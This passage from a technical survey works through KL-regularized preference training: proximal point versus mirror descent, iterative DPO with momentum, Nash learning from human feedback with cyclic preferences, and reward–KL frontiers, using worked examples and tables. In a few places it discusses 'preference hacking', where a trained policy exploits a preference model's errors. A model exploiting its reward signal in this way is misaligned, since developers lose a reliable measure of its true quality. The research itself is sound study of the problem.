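| 3 | 3 | 0.547 | 0.875 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.012 |
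| Limit | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.013 |

The starting point does not affect the limit either, as long as it gives every response some probability. Suppose developers run three rounds of full resets, reach a tilt of 3, and then restore the penalty toward the original base model. The tilt falls to 2, 1.5 and 1.25 over the next three rounds and continues toward 1.

A weak penalty takes a long time to have this effect. With η = 1 and β = 0.01, halving the distance takes about 70 rounds, and the first few rounds would be hard to distinguish from a run with full resets. At β = 0 the factor is 1, so nothing pulls the policy back and the tilt grows by η every round. This is the same as the full-reset case, with a penalty of 1/η per nat.

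Sokota and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the solution to the current policy shrinks by at least a factor of 1 + ηβ per round. In games they need η to be small, because each player's payoffs change as the other player's policy does. A fixed reward doesn't change with the policy, so any η works. In the example, the divergence falls from 0.142 to 0.038 to 0.010, roughly a factor of four per round instead of the guaranteed two, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance close to the optimum.

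Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to tasks with many steps, where the value of an action depends on what the policy does later. They find geometric convergence for every η. The number of rounds needed for an error of ε is on the order of

((1 + ηβ)/(ηβ·(1 − γ)))·log(1/ε),

where γ is the factor by which the task discounts each later step. Once η reaches 1/β, raising it further can at most halve this number. If the value estimates or the updates are slightly wrong, convergence continues at the same rate until it reaches an error floor.

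Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm most often associated with RLHF, has roughly this two-anchor structure when developers combine it with a KL penalty toward the base model. PPO itself restrains each update relative to the policy that generated the current batch. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes three ways to do this. Most implementations clip the ratio between new and old probabilities, which stops rewarding changes beyond a set range. The alternatives are two KL penalties, KL(π_old‖π) and KL(π‖π_old). Only KL(π‖π_old) is the proximal penalty used here, and Hsu and colleagues note that theorists had focused on it but nobody had studied it empirically.

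The choice of update rule can affect whether training finds the best action. In one test with 100 possible actions, half earned nothing, nearly all the others earned about 0.5, and a single best action earned 1 on average. Clipped PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of its runs. Cutting the learning rate a hundredfold still left 15% of runs stuck, while the version with KL(π‖π_old) found the best action in all 20 runs. This is a toy problem, but it shows that an update rule can resemble a proximal step without having its guarantee.

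Developers can also combine the two schemes by keeping an anchor for several rounds and then replacing it. With β = η = 1 and a new anchor after every three rounds, each block of three adds 0.875 to the tilt. The tilt grows without bound, though more slowly than with a reset after every round, so the policy converges to the same limit as long as the resets continue. This argument assumes a fixed reward. For games, *NashDreamer*, a 2026 paper on games with hidden information, reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet changes.

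*NashDreamer* adds that a fixed magnet with a positive weight has a drawback in games, because the players settle near an equilibrium but never exactly at one.

### When the update linearizes the penalty

With a penalty toward the base model in the objective, the proximal point method and mirror descent no longer coincide, because the KL divergence is curved. The two-anchor update above keeps this penalty whole. Mirror descent replaces it with its tangent at πₜ, which amounts to subtracting β·log(πₜ/π_base) from each response's reward and then taking an ordinary step:

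πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ^(1 − ηβ) · π_base^(ηβ) · exp(ηU).

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses an update of this form for conversations with several turns. Each update multiplies the distance between the log-odds and their optimum by 1 − ηβ instead of 1/(1 + ηβ). Both updates have the same fixed point, π_β.

Linearizing the penalty does affect which step sizes are safe. With β = 1 and η = 1, the linearized update reaches the optimum in one round. With η = 1.5, it overshoots and then converges, with tilts of 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125 in the first three rounds. With η = 2.5, it diverges, with tilts of 2.5, −1.25 and 4.375. A negative tilt favors low rewards, so the policy gives A, the worst response, 89% of the time in the second round, then C 95% of the time in the third. The update that keeps the full penalty cannot overshoot or diverge,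 because each round multiplies its error by a factor between 0 and 1.

Sokota and colleagues show that the two versions differ only in how they scale the step size. A step of η with the whole penalty equals a linearized step of η/(1 + ηβ), which is always below 1/β, where overshooting begins. The linearized update with η = 0.5 therefore reproduces the sequence 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 exactly.

Lang and colleagues avoid large steps by shrinking η over time, and they prove that the divergence from the solution falls at least as fast as 1/t. Their main algorithm learns from direct comparisons between conversations, but they also prove convergence for a learned reward, where the limit is the usual KL-regularized optimum. When they trained language models, they dropped the penalty for moving away from the latest policy and kept only the penalty for moving away from the fixed reference, which they judged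 to provide enough stability. According to the theory, this leaves the target unchanged, though they expected that restoring the dropped penalty would improve performance.

### Iterative DPO as a proximal point method

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It solves the tilted-policy formula for the reward, β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, and fits this expression to the raters' choices. In iterative DPO, developers repeat the process with new responses from the latest model. In their work on math agents, Xiong and colleagues credited this approach and its variants with some of the best open models of 2024.

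The target of an iterative method depends on whether the method updates its reference policy. Some methods use the latest model only to generate new preference pairs and keep the original reference, so their target is the fixed-anchor optimum however many rounds they run. Others also make the latest model the new reference. He, Yuan and Gu (2024) analyzed this second practice in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* and pointed out that it resembles the proximal point method, with KL divergence as the distance penalty.

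It is only a resemblance because each round fits a new reward to new data. If Uᵢ is the reward that round i fits, the policy after t rounds is proportional to

π_base(y)·exp((U₁(y) + U₂(y) + … + Uₜ(y))/β).

Every round's reward stays in this sum. Errors that vary randomly from round to round partly cancel, so they shrink relative to the true differences in reward, but an error shared by every round accumulates as fast as the true reward does.

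For their convergence results, He and colleagues assume that a fixed reward generates the preferences through the Bradley–Terry model. They also assume that tilting any policy in the allowed set by the true reward gives another policy in the set, and that the log-ratios between policies in the set, multiplied by β, never exceed a limit R. With T rounds and unlimited data, average reward then comes within about β/T of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the bound for exact resets. If the best response also beats every other by at least Δ, the policy approaches the optimal one exponentially fast, with an exponent proportional to TΔ/β.

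Limited data adds another error term, which shrinks with more pairs per round but grows with the number of rounds. This part of the result is weaker than it looks because the assumptions, taken literally, contradict each other. If a set contains the tilt of each of its members, it also contains the tilt of that tilt, and so on, and the log-ratios along this sequence eventually exceed any fixed R. Restricting the set to policies reachable in T rounds removes the contradiction, but R must then grow with T.

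He and colleagues also proposed a faster variant, accelerated preference optimization, based on Nesterov's momentum method. After each round, it pushes the policy further in the direction it just moved, by a fraction α of the last change in log-probabilities. The extrapolated policy becomes the next anchor. With a fixed reward, β = 1 and α = 0.3, the first three rounds add 1, 1.3 and 1.39 to the tilt, and later increments approach 1/(1 − α) ≈ 1.43. After three rounds the tilt is 3.69 instead of 3, and the policy in the running example gives C 84% of the time instead of 55%.

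Momentum usually provides a larger speedup than this. Ahn shows how Nesterov's method improves the error of gradient descent on smooth convex problems from the order of 1/T to 1/T², whereas here momentum only multiplies the error by 1 − α. Apart from the coverage terms, the error bounds depend on α and β only through the product (1 − α)·β, so according to this theory a developer could get much the same effect by lowering β. Extrapolation is attractive in practice because it needs no further data or training.

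Their experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each round the model answered new prompts, an automatic ranker called PairRM scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a training pair. The researchers evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-Turbo's own. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Before this training, the model scored 17.11.

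| Round | Iterative DPO | With momentum (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.35 | 25.35 |
| 2 | 26.92 | 29.56 |
| 3 | 29.95 | 31.73 |

The pattern fits the theory, since two rounds with momentum nearly match three without it. But the final difference is only 1.78 points, and the results were sensitive to α. The policy extrapolated after the first round had a win rate of 25.30 at α = 0.2, 28.23 at α = 0.3 and 24.40 at α = 0.4. The theory does not predict these jumps, which suggests that much of the measured gain could be noise. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, both methods ended slightly below the untrained model's overall average of 7.64 out of 10, at 7.53 with momentum and 7.43 without. Momentum did better on the five categories closest to the training data, scoring 9.57 against 9.14.

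Answer length shows the accumulating tilt more clearly. The untrained model's answers averaged 1,676 characters, and three rounds of iterative DPO raised the average to 2,369, then 2,529, then 2,736. With momentum, it reached 2,950 in the third round. He and colleagues attribute the growth to PairRM, which tends to pick longer answers, and note that the effect builds up as the model trains on its own output.

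## What is the target when preferences cannot be written as a single reward?

When raters' preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can represent them. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between the model and a copy of itself. A fixed anchor biases this equilibrium toward the base model, and periodically resetting the anchor to the current model removes the bias. Mirror descent and the proximal point method give identical updates for a fixed reward, but when preferences are cyclic, mirror descent can circle the equilibrium indefinitely while the proximal point method converges to it.

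### A cycle that no reward fits

Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C. The first ranks them C > A > B, the second B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a Bradley–Terry reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example.

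Developers can still fit a reward to such data, but the result depends on which responses the raters saw. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting reward reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that generated the data, though not the individual comparisons. Suppose the base model gives A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. (C is more common here than in the earlier example so that the cycle appears within a few rounds.) Against this model's responses, C wins 55% of comparisons, A 53% and B 42%, counting a tie as half a win. The fitted reward therefore ranks C first. Once training has made C common, B wins most often, and a reward fitted to new data ranks B first. Developers who alternate between fitting and training could keep going around the cycle indefinitely.

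### The preference game

The alternative to a single reward is to model the comparisons directly. A preference model P(y ≻ y′) gives the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y′, and P(π ≻ π′) is the average of this probability when y is drawn from policy π and y′ from policy π′.

A Condorcet winner, a single response that a majority prefers to each of the others, is the obvious target when one exists. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) notes that one may not exist, and the cycle has none. A policy that mixes responses can do better than any single response. If two players each choose a policy and each player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. This policy is called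 the von Neumann winner, and the game is in Nash equilibrium when both players use it. In the cycle, it gives each response a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that this target reflects the diversity of raters better than a reward does. In one of their examples, three types of rater are almost equally common, and a tiny change in their proportions switches the reward-maximizing policy from always giving one response to always giving another. The equilibrium still gives each of the three responses about a third of the time. This advantage depends on the preferences forming a cycle. If there are only two responses and 51% of raters prefer A, the equilibrium always gives A, just as reward maximization does.

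Adding the KL penalty gives the payoff

P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref),

so each player pays for its own divergence from the anchor. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, π_β, for any positive β. If the opponent stays at π_β, a response's win rate against it is an ordinary fixed reward, and the best reply is the tilted policy. At equilibrium that reply must be π_β itself:

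π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_β)/β).

This equation no longer gives π_β in closed form, because π_β appears on both sides. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the tilt can change the log-odds between two responses by at most 1/β. Rewards have no such cap, so a β for preferences is not comparable with a β for rewards. The two targets can differ even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Munos and colleagues construct a restricted set of policies in which the policy with the highest average reward loses to another 50 times out of 99.

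The next table shows the equilibrium for the cycle at several values of β, with the base model as a fixed anchor. The last column is the win rate of a policy that always gives C. This policy is the best reply in every row except the last, where all replies tie.

| β | A | B | C | Win rate of always giving C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 56% |
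| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 51% |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |

The bias toward the base model disappears only as β goes to zero, and weakening the penalty doesn't steadily make the policy harder to beat. At β = 0.1, the policy is easier to beat than the base model because B, the only response that beats C, has lost much of its probability.

### Why mirror descent can circle

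In the game, a response's payoff depends on the opponent, which changes whenever the policy does. Mirror descent uses the win rates against the old policy, and the proximal point method uses those against the new one:

- Mirror descent: πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ·exp(η·P(y ≻ πₜ))
- Proximal point: πₜ₊₁ ∝ πₜ·exp(η·P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁))

The table shows both methods starting from the base model with η = 6, which means a penalty of 1/6 per nat for moving away from the latest policy. Neither method has a lasting penalty for moving away from the base model.

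| Round | Mirror descent: A, B, C | Proximal point: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.56 | 0.36, 0.16, 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.02, 0.27, 0.70 | 0.22, 0.42, 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.03, 0.92, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.35, 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | 0.34, 0.29, 0.36 |

Under mirror descent, the favorite changes from A to C to B and back to A, because each favorite makes the response that beats it more attractive. The policy also spirals away from the equilibrium. In this game, the divergence KL(equilibrium‖πₜ) rises by exactly KL(πₜ‖πₜ₊₁) each round under mirror descent and falls by exactly KL(πₜ₊₁‖πₜ) under the proximal point method. Over the 16 rounds, it grows from 0.24 to 1.34 nats with mirror descent and shrinks to about 0.004 nats with the proximal point method.

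Although the mirror descent policies circle, their average converges to the equilibrium if the steps are suitably small. Over T rounds, the log-odds of A against B change by ηT times the difference between their win rates against the average policy. If the policy returns to where it started, that difference must be zero. The same holds for every pair, so all responses do equally well against the average, which makes it an equilibrium. The policies in the table don't quite return to their starting point, and the average of the first 16 is 0.25, 0.41 and 0.34.

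This average isn't very practical for language models, because using a mixture of policies means storing every past model and picking one at random for each response. Researchers therefore look for last-iterate convergence, in which the final model itself approaches the equilibrium. The proximal point method provides it, but each round requires solving a new game.

### Reaching the regularized equilibrium

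Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, avoids solving a game in each round by changing the opponent. It first mixes the current policy with the base model,

mₜ ∝ πₜ^(1 − ηβ) · π_base^(ηβ),

and then takes a mirror descent step from this mixture and against it:

πₜ₊₁ ∝ mₜ·exp(η·P(y ≻ mₜ)).

With η = 2/(β(t + 2)), the final policy satisfies

KL(π_β‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²·(T + 1)).

Nash-MD converges to the regularized equilibrium, so the bias toward the base model remains. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* introduces a linearized update for conversations that starts from the same mixture as Nash-MD but plays against πₜ. This update also converges to the regularized equilibrium, but its guaranteed speed depends on the base model's smallest positive probability, which is tiny for a language model. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on this probability.

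The proof assumes that the preference probabilities are known and that each update is exact. Even then, the bound is weak when β is small. At β = 0.008, the value in the paper's experiments, the bound guarantees a divergence below 1 nat only after about 125,000 rounds.

Those experiments trained models to summarize Reddit posts for 10,000 gradient steps. The experiments kept the base model's share of the opponent constant, although the theorem requires it to shrink. They also mixed the two models one token at a time, which gives a different distribution from mixing whole responses. PaLM 2 Large, a separate language model, judged the results.

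| Opponent during training | Win rate against base model | Win rate against RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture with 12.5% base model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Base model only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

According to the new judge, the model trained only against the base model beat the base model least often of the three. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits the preference model's errors against one particular opponent. They caution against treating the table as a comparison with RLHF, because the RLHF model used a separate reward model and a different β.

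Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, address the gap between exact updates and neural networks. They first study self-play with gradient steps on a model's weights. Their convergence proof needs β to be large enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in the weights. To remove this requirement, they add a second anchor. Each outer round approximately solves a game in which both players pay β per nat for distance from the base model and 1/η per nat for distance from the last outer policy. The result satisfies

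KL(π_β‖πₖ) ≤ (1 + ηβ/2)⁻ᵏ·KL(π_β‖π_base) + 2ε/β²,

where ε measures the error in solving each inner game. As with a fixed reward, the second anchor changes the speed and leaves the target alone. Smaller η makes the inner games easier but requires more of them.

The full guarantee also assumes that a policy with a small gradient is nearly optimal, up to an error term for the network's limitations. To reach an error of δ, the method needs on the order of 1/δ² comparisons when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, and 1/δ⁴ for a more general model with varying prompts. In the table case, the constants depend on the smallest base probability, so these rates are not very informative when the policy chooses among whole responses.

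The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past weights as the second anchor. Tiapkin and colleagues tested it on random preference games with 100 responses. Nash Prox came closest to equilibrium, while online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, diverged. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on about 80,000 prompts. Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons against the base model, 53.4% against online DPO and 56.3% against online IPO, a self-play method without the second anchor.

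These margins are statistically significant, but they don't isolate the effect of the second anchor. The best Nash Prox run used β = 0.001, while the best runs of the other two methods used 0.01, so Nash Prox had a target further from the base model. Online DPO also beat online IPO, with a 52.8% win rate, even though only online IPO is designed for cyclic preferences. This suggests that cycles mattered little for this judge and these prompts.

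### Removing the bias with resets

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, aim for the equilibrium of the original game, without the KL penalty. Their method starts with the two-anchor update of Sokota and colleagues:

πₜ₊₁ = the π that maximizes P(π ≻ πₜ) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η)·KL(π‖πₜ).

While π_ref is fixed, the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of 1 + ηβ per round, as long as η ≤ β/L². Here L measures how strongly the payoffs respond to changes in the policies. If L = 1 and η is set to its largest allowed value, β, halving the divergence takes at most about 18 rounds at β = 0.2 and about 6,900 at β = 0.01.

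The method then makes the regularized equilibrium the new reference policy and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that solving each game exactly brings the reference closer to the nearest equilibrium of the original game, and that the sequence of references converges to such an equilibrium. The proximal point columns above show this process with β = 1/6. The first reset barely changes the base model's preference for A, but after 16 resets the three responses are almost equally likely. The fast rate applies within each regularized game, and the theorem gives no rate for the sequence of resets.

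The implementation departs from this theory by freezing the opponent as well as the reference policy between resets, to save memory. Each block of training then has a fixed reward, the win rate against the frozen model, and its target is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_ref)/β). Moving to this target is a mirror descent step with η = 1/β, the kind of update that spirals outward in the table. The convergence proof therefore doesn't apply to the implementation, although three or four resets may be too few for a cycle to show.

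In a safety experiment with Gemma-2B, a separate model scored how harmful the responses were, so lower scores are safer. The score fell from 6.37 before training to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over three rounds of self-play. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play reached only −4.18. Keeping the reference fixed also gave worse results than updating it. On general benchmarks, four rounds with Llama-3-8B raised the average score only from 33.16 to 33.95.

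Wang and colleagues take their fixed-reference result as confirmation that training with a fixed reference converges only to the regularized equilibrium. But resetting the reference would improve the safety score even if a single reward described the preferences perfectly, because each reset weakens the effective KL penalty. Wang and colleagues chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension, which makes it a poor test of cyclic preferences.

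Optimistic multiplicative weights, a form of mirror descent that predicts the opponent's next move from its last one, can remove the bias without resets. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and Du (2025) prove that the algorithm's last iterate converges to the original equilibrium without a KL penalty, at a geometric rate after an initial phase. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. The three-way cycle has one, but a language model's full set of responses almost certainly doesn't, because it includes gibberish that loses to any sensible answer.

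### What an equilibrium does not guarantee

An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons according to the preference model that defines the game. If that model is wrong, the policy is optimal for the wrong game. For example, some of Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have favored summaries that copied whole sentences. A preference model that learned this habit perfectly would rank copied summaries higher, so the equilibrium policy would copy too. Removing the bias toward the base model makes such errors more harmful, because that bias limits how far the policy can go to exploit them.

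*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that most analyses treat the preference game as fixed and known. When a model has to learn the game from comparisons, its data must cover both its current responses and the opponents that would expose its mistakes.

The judge may not define a consistent game. The theory assumes that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1, so the order in which the responses are presented cannot matter. When Tiapkin and colleagues showed their final judge each pair in both orders, its two verdicts disagreed in about 40% of cases. They excluded those pairs, so the reported win rates cover only the pairs with consistent verdicts.

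## How does the strength of the anchor trade reward against base-model behavior?

Lowering β raises the target's average proxy reward and moves the target further from the base model. At any β, the last nat of divergence adds β units of reward, so as β falls, each further gain in reward requires more divergence than the one before. With a weak anchor, the target loses variety among responses whose scores differ even slightly, but responses with exactly equal scores keep their relative proportions from the base model.

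### The reward–KL frontier

The trade-off follows from the normalizing constant. As a function of the tilt λ = 1/β, it is Z(λ) = Σ π_base(y)·exp(λ·U(y)). The derivative of log Z is the tilted policy's average reward, and differentiating again gives the variance of that reward, two identities that *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses to study reward models. Taking the logarithm of the tilted-policy formula and averaging it over the tilted policy's responses gives the divergence:

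KL = λ·E[U] − log Z(λ).

When we differentiate this, the two E[U] terms cancel, which leaves

dE[U]/dλ = Var(U) and dKL/dλ = λ·Var(U).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the KL identity to prove that the divergence never falls as the tilt grows. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BRAT*, give both results as integrals of the variance. Dividing one derivative by the other cancels the variance:

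dE[U]/dKL = 1/λ = β.

The table applies this to the running example, in which the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3.

| λ | β | Average reward | Variance of reward | KL from base (nats) | Reward gained per nat since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
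| 3 | 0.33 | 2.05 | 1.14 | 3.45 | 0.39 |

Each number in the last column lies between the β in its row and the β in the row above, as the derivative implies.

These points lie on a frontier, meaning that no policy gets more reward for the same divergence. If one did, its objective would be higher than the tilted policy's, and the tilted policy is the optimum. (The frontier concerns proxy reward only. True reward may rise or fall along it.)

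The frontier is steepest at the base model. For a small tilt, reward grows in proportion to λ but divergence only in proportion to λ², so the first 0.01 nats of divergence raise the average reward by about 0.07. At β = 1/3, raising it by another 0.07 takes about 0.2 nats.

The variance determines how sensitive the target is to β. In the example it is high around λ = 3, where B and C are both common. Between λ = 2 and λ = 4, the average reward rises from 1.03 to 2.81 and the divergence rises from 0.87 to 6.04 nats. Beyond λ = 4 the reward rises little, and the frontier ends at a reward of 3 and a divergence of log 1000, or 6.91 nats. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* analyzes a continuous reward whose variance falls only as 1/λ². In that case the divergence has no limit and grows roughly as log λ, because there are always rarer responses with slightly higher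 scores.

### Penalties, budgets and the scale of the reward

The target depends on the reward only through U/β, so two developers who both use β = 0.05 may have very different targets if their rewards are on different scales.

Some algorithms also change the reward scale from prompt to prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. In a group of eight responses where right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the rescaled gap between right and wrong is 2.83 if one response is right, but 1.87 if four are. The same β is therefore a weaker penalty on the harder prompt. Zhou and colleagues point out that this division inflates rare outcomes when nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

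Developers can avoid part of the scale problem by choosing a KL budget instead of a penalty. They maximize reward subject to KL ≤ κ, and β becomes the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint. The divergence rises steadily with the tilt, so each budget small enough to constrain the policy determines a single tilt. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses this relationship to set the tilt of an adversary that reweights simulated environments. In the running example, a budget of 0.87 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5. If all the rewards were ten times larger, the budget would still give that policy, but with β = 0.5 the policy would produce C almost every time.

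Because of this independence from scale, noise in the rewards can move the policy far from the base model. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C were 0, 0.01 and 0.03, differences small enough to be noise. With a penalty of β = 1/3, the target would hardly differ from the base model. With a budget of 3.45 nats, the policy would still use the whole budget, and C's probability would rise from 0.1% to 55%.

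Using one β for every prompt puts more of the total divergence on prompts where more reward is available, because the last nat adds reward at the same rate on every prompt. A budget on the average divergence over all prompts gives the same allocation. Ziegler and colleagues used an average budget when they adjusted β to hold the divergence near 10 nats. An equal budget for each prompt gives a different allocation, since it allows as much divergence where the scores barely differ as where they differ a lot.

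### When a rare response overtakes a common one

Two responses are equally likely under the target when the reward term exactly offsets the difference in their base probabilities. For a common response y₁ and a rarer response y₂ with a higher score, this happens at

λ = log(π_base(y₁)/π_base(y₂)) / (U(y₂) − U(y₁)).

C overtakes B at λ = log(299)/2, or about 2.85, which corresponds to β = 0.35. At that point, B and C each have a probability of 47%. B overtakes A at λ = 0.85, so B is the most likely response for every β between 0.35 and 1.18. A developer who lowered β from 1 to 0.4 and saw that B was still the most likely response could easily conclude that the result was stable.

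GX-Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on a policy with 100 possible outputs and two high-reward regions. One region had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the base policy, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The formula gives a threshold of β ≈ 0.132 for these values. Consistent with this, the more probable region in their simulations changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. They describe β as a knob for choosing between solutions that are likely under the base policy and rarer ones with higher reward.

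The change can be more abrupt for real text. In the example, moving the odds of C against B from 1:10 to 10:1 requires reducing β from 0.59 to 0.25. But the probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by a factor of e⁵⁰, because each is a product of hundreds of token probabilities. Reducing β by about 9% is then enough to produce the same shift in odds.

### How the target concentrates

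If two responses are equally likely under the base model, their odds under the target are exp(ΔU/β), where ΔU is the difference in reward. With a difference of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, and get odds above 10⁴³ to 1.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward difference of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer one response and 47.5% prefer the other. A weak anchor turns this nearly even split into near certainty, so the target policy almost never gives the response that the minority prefers.

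*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, the loss of all but one or a few kinds of response. Its proof correctly shows that the optimal policy gives every response a positive probability if the reference policy does. That doesn't rule out mode collapse, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

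GX-Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a target diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability. They argue that common settings fail this test. If rewards differ and β is small, the highest-scoring response gets nearly all the probability, and if rewards are equal, the target inherits any imbalance in the base model.

They also show that reversing the penalty does not cure this. Researchers often describe KL(π‖π_ref) as "mode-seeking" and the reversed, or forward, divergence KL(π_ref‖π) as "mass-covering", and some have switched to the forward version in the hope of greater diversity. Its optimum has a different form:

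π(y) = β·π_ref(y)/(Λ − U(y)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example at β = 1, this gives A 23%, B 15% and C 62%. C is far more common than the 1.3% it gets under the usual penalty, and B is less common than A even though B scores higher. At β = 0.1, C has 96%. The lower-scoring responses fade in proportion to β rather than exponentially, which is a real difference, but the policy still concentrates on C. Responses with equal rewards also keep their base ratios, because they share the same denominator. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) is more optimistic about changing the divergence to preserve diversity.

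### What a weak anchor keeps

When right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the target's log-odds of being right equal the base model's log-odds plus 1/β. Dymetman recommends using this relationship to choose a target accuracy instead of β, which is harder to interpret. If the base model is right 20% of the time, a target accuracy of 90% requires β = 0.28, and 99.9% requires β = 0.12. At β = 0.01, the target is wrong only about once in 10⁴³ responses, so lowering β to 0.001 makes no practical difference to the target.

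As the anchor weakens, the divergence in this example rises toward a limit of log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, and the target approaches the base model conditioned on being right. Right answers keep the same proportions relative to one another as in the base model, no matter how weak the anchor is.

This protection requires exact ties. Suppose a developer adds a small bonus of 0.01 for brevity. At β = 0.001, the bonus multiplies the odds of a response that earns it, relative to an equally correct response that does not, by about 22,000. Scores from a learned reward model almost never tie, so a weak anchor protects very little when one is used.

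The effect of β also depends on whether the reward is assigned to individual responses or to groups of them. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group responses into strategies and give each strategy a single effective reward. They prove that if the gap between the best and second-best strategies is large enough relative to β, nearly all of the target's probability goes to the best one. Suppose two strategies are equally common in the base model, and one is right 95% of the time and the other 90%. If each strategy counts as one action with its average reward, the odds at β = 0.001 are e⁵⁰ to 1 in favor of the better one. If the target reweights individual responses instead, each strategy keeps its right answers and loses almost all its wrong ones, so the split is about 51 to 49. The response-level calculation is appropriate for a model that writes its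 own reasoning, because the model controls every step. The theorem therefore does not show that the exact target for individual responses gives the second strategy almost no probability.

Trained models can still lose variety that their target would keep. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random, and rewarded both answers equally if they were correctly formatted. Across different values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, the base model's more likely answer. Always answering 1 is close to the target if the base model strongly favors 1, but the runs that settled on 2 moved away from the target. A model of this size can easily represent a mixture of two answers, so limited capacity does not explain the result.

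Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the learning dynamics. Under gradient ascent on average reward, the log-odds of outcome i against outcome j change at the rate

pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the policy's average. If two right answers earn the same reward while wrong answers remain, the more common one gains faster. Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is therefore inevitable and that a KL penalty merely opposes it. That is too strong for the regularized objective, whose unique optimum keeps the base ratio for any positive β. But when β is small, the force that restores this ratio is weak too, so a finite training run may end far from it.

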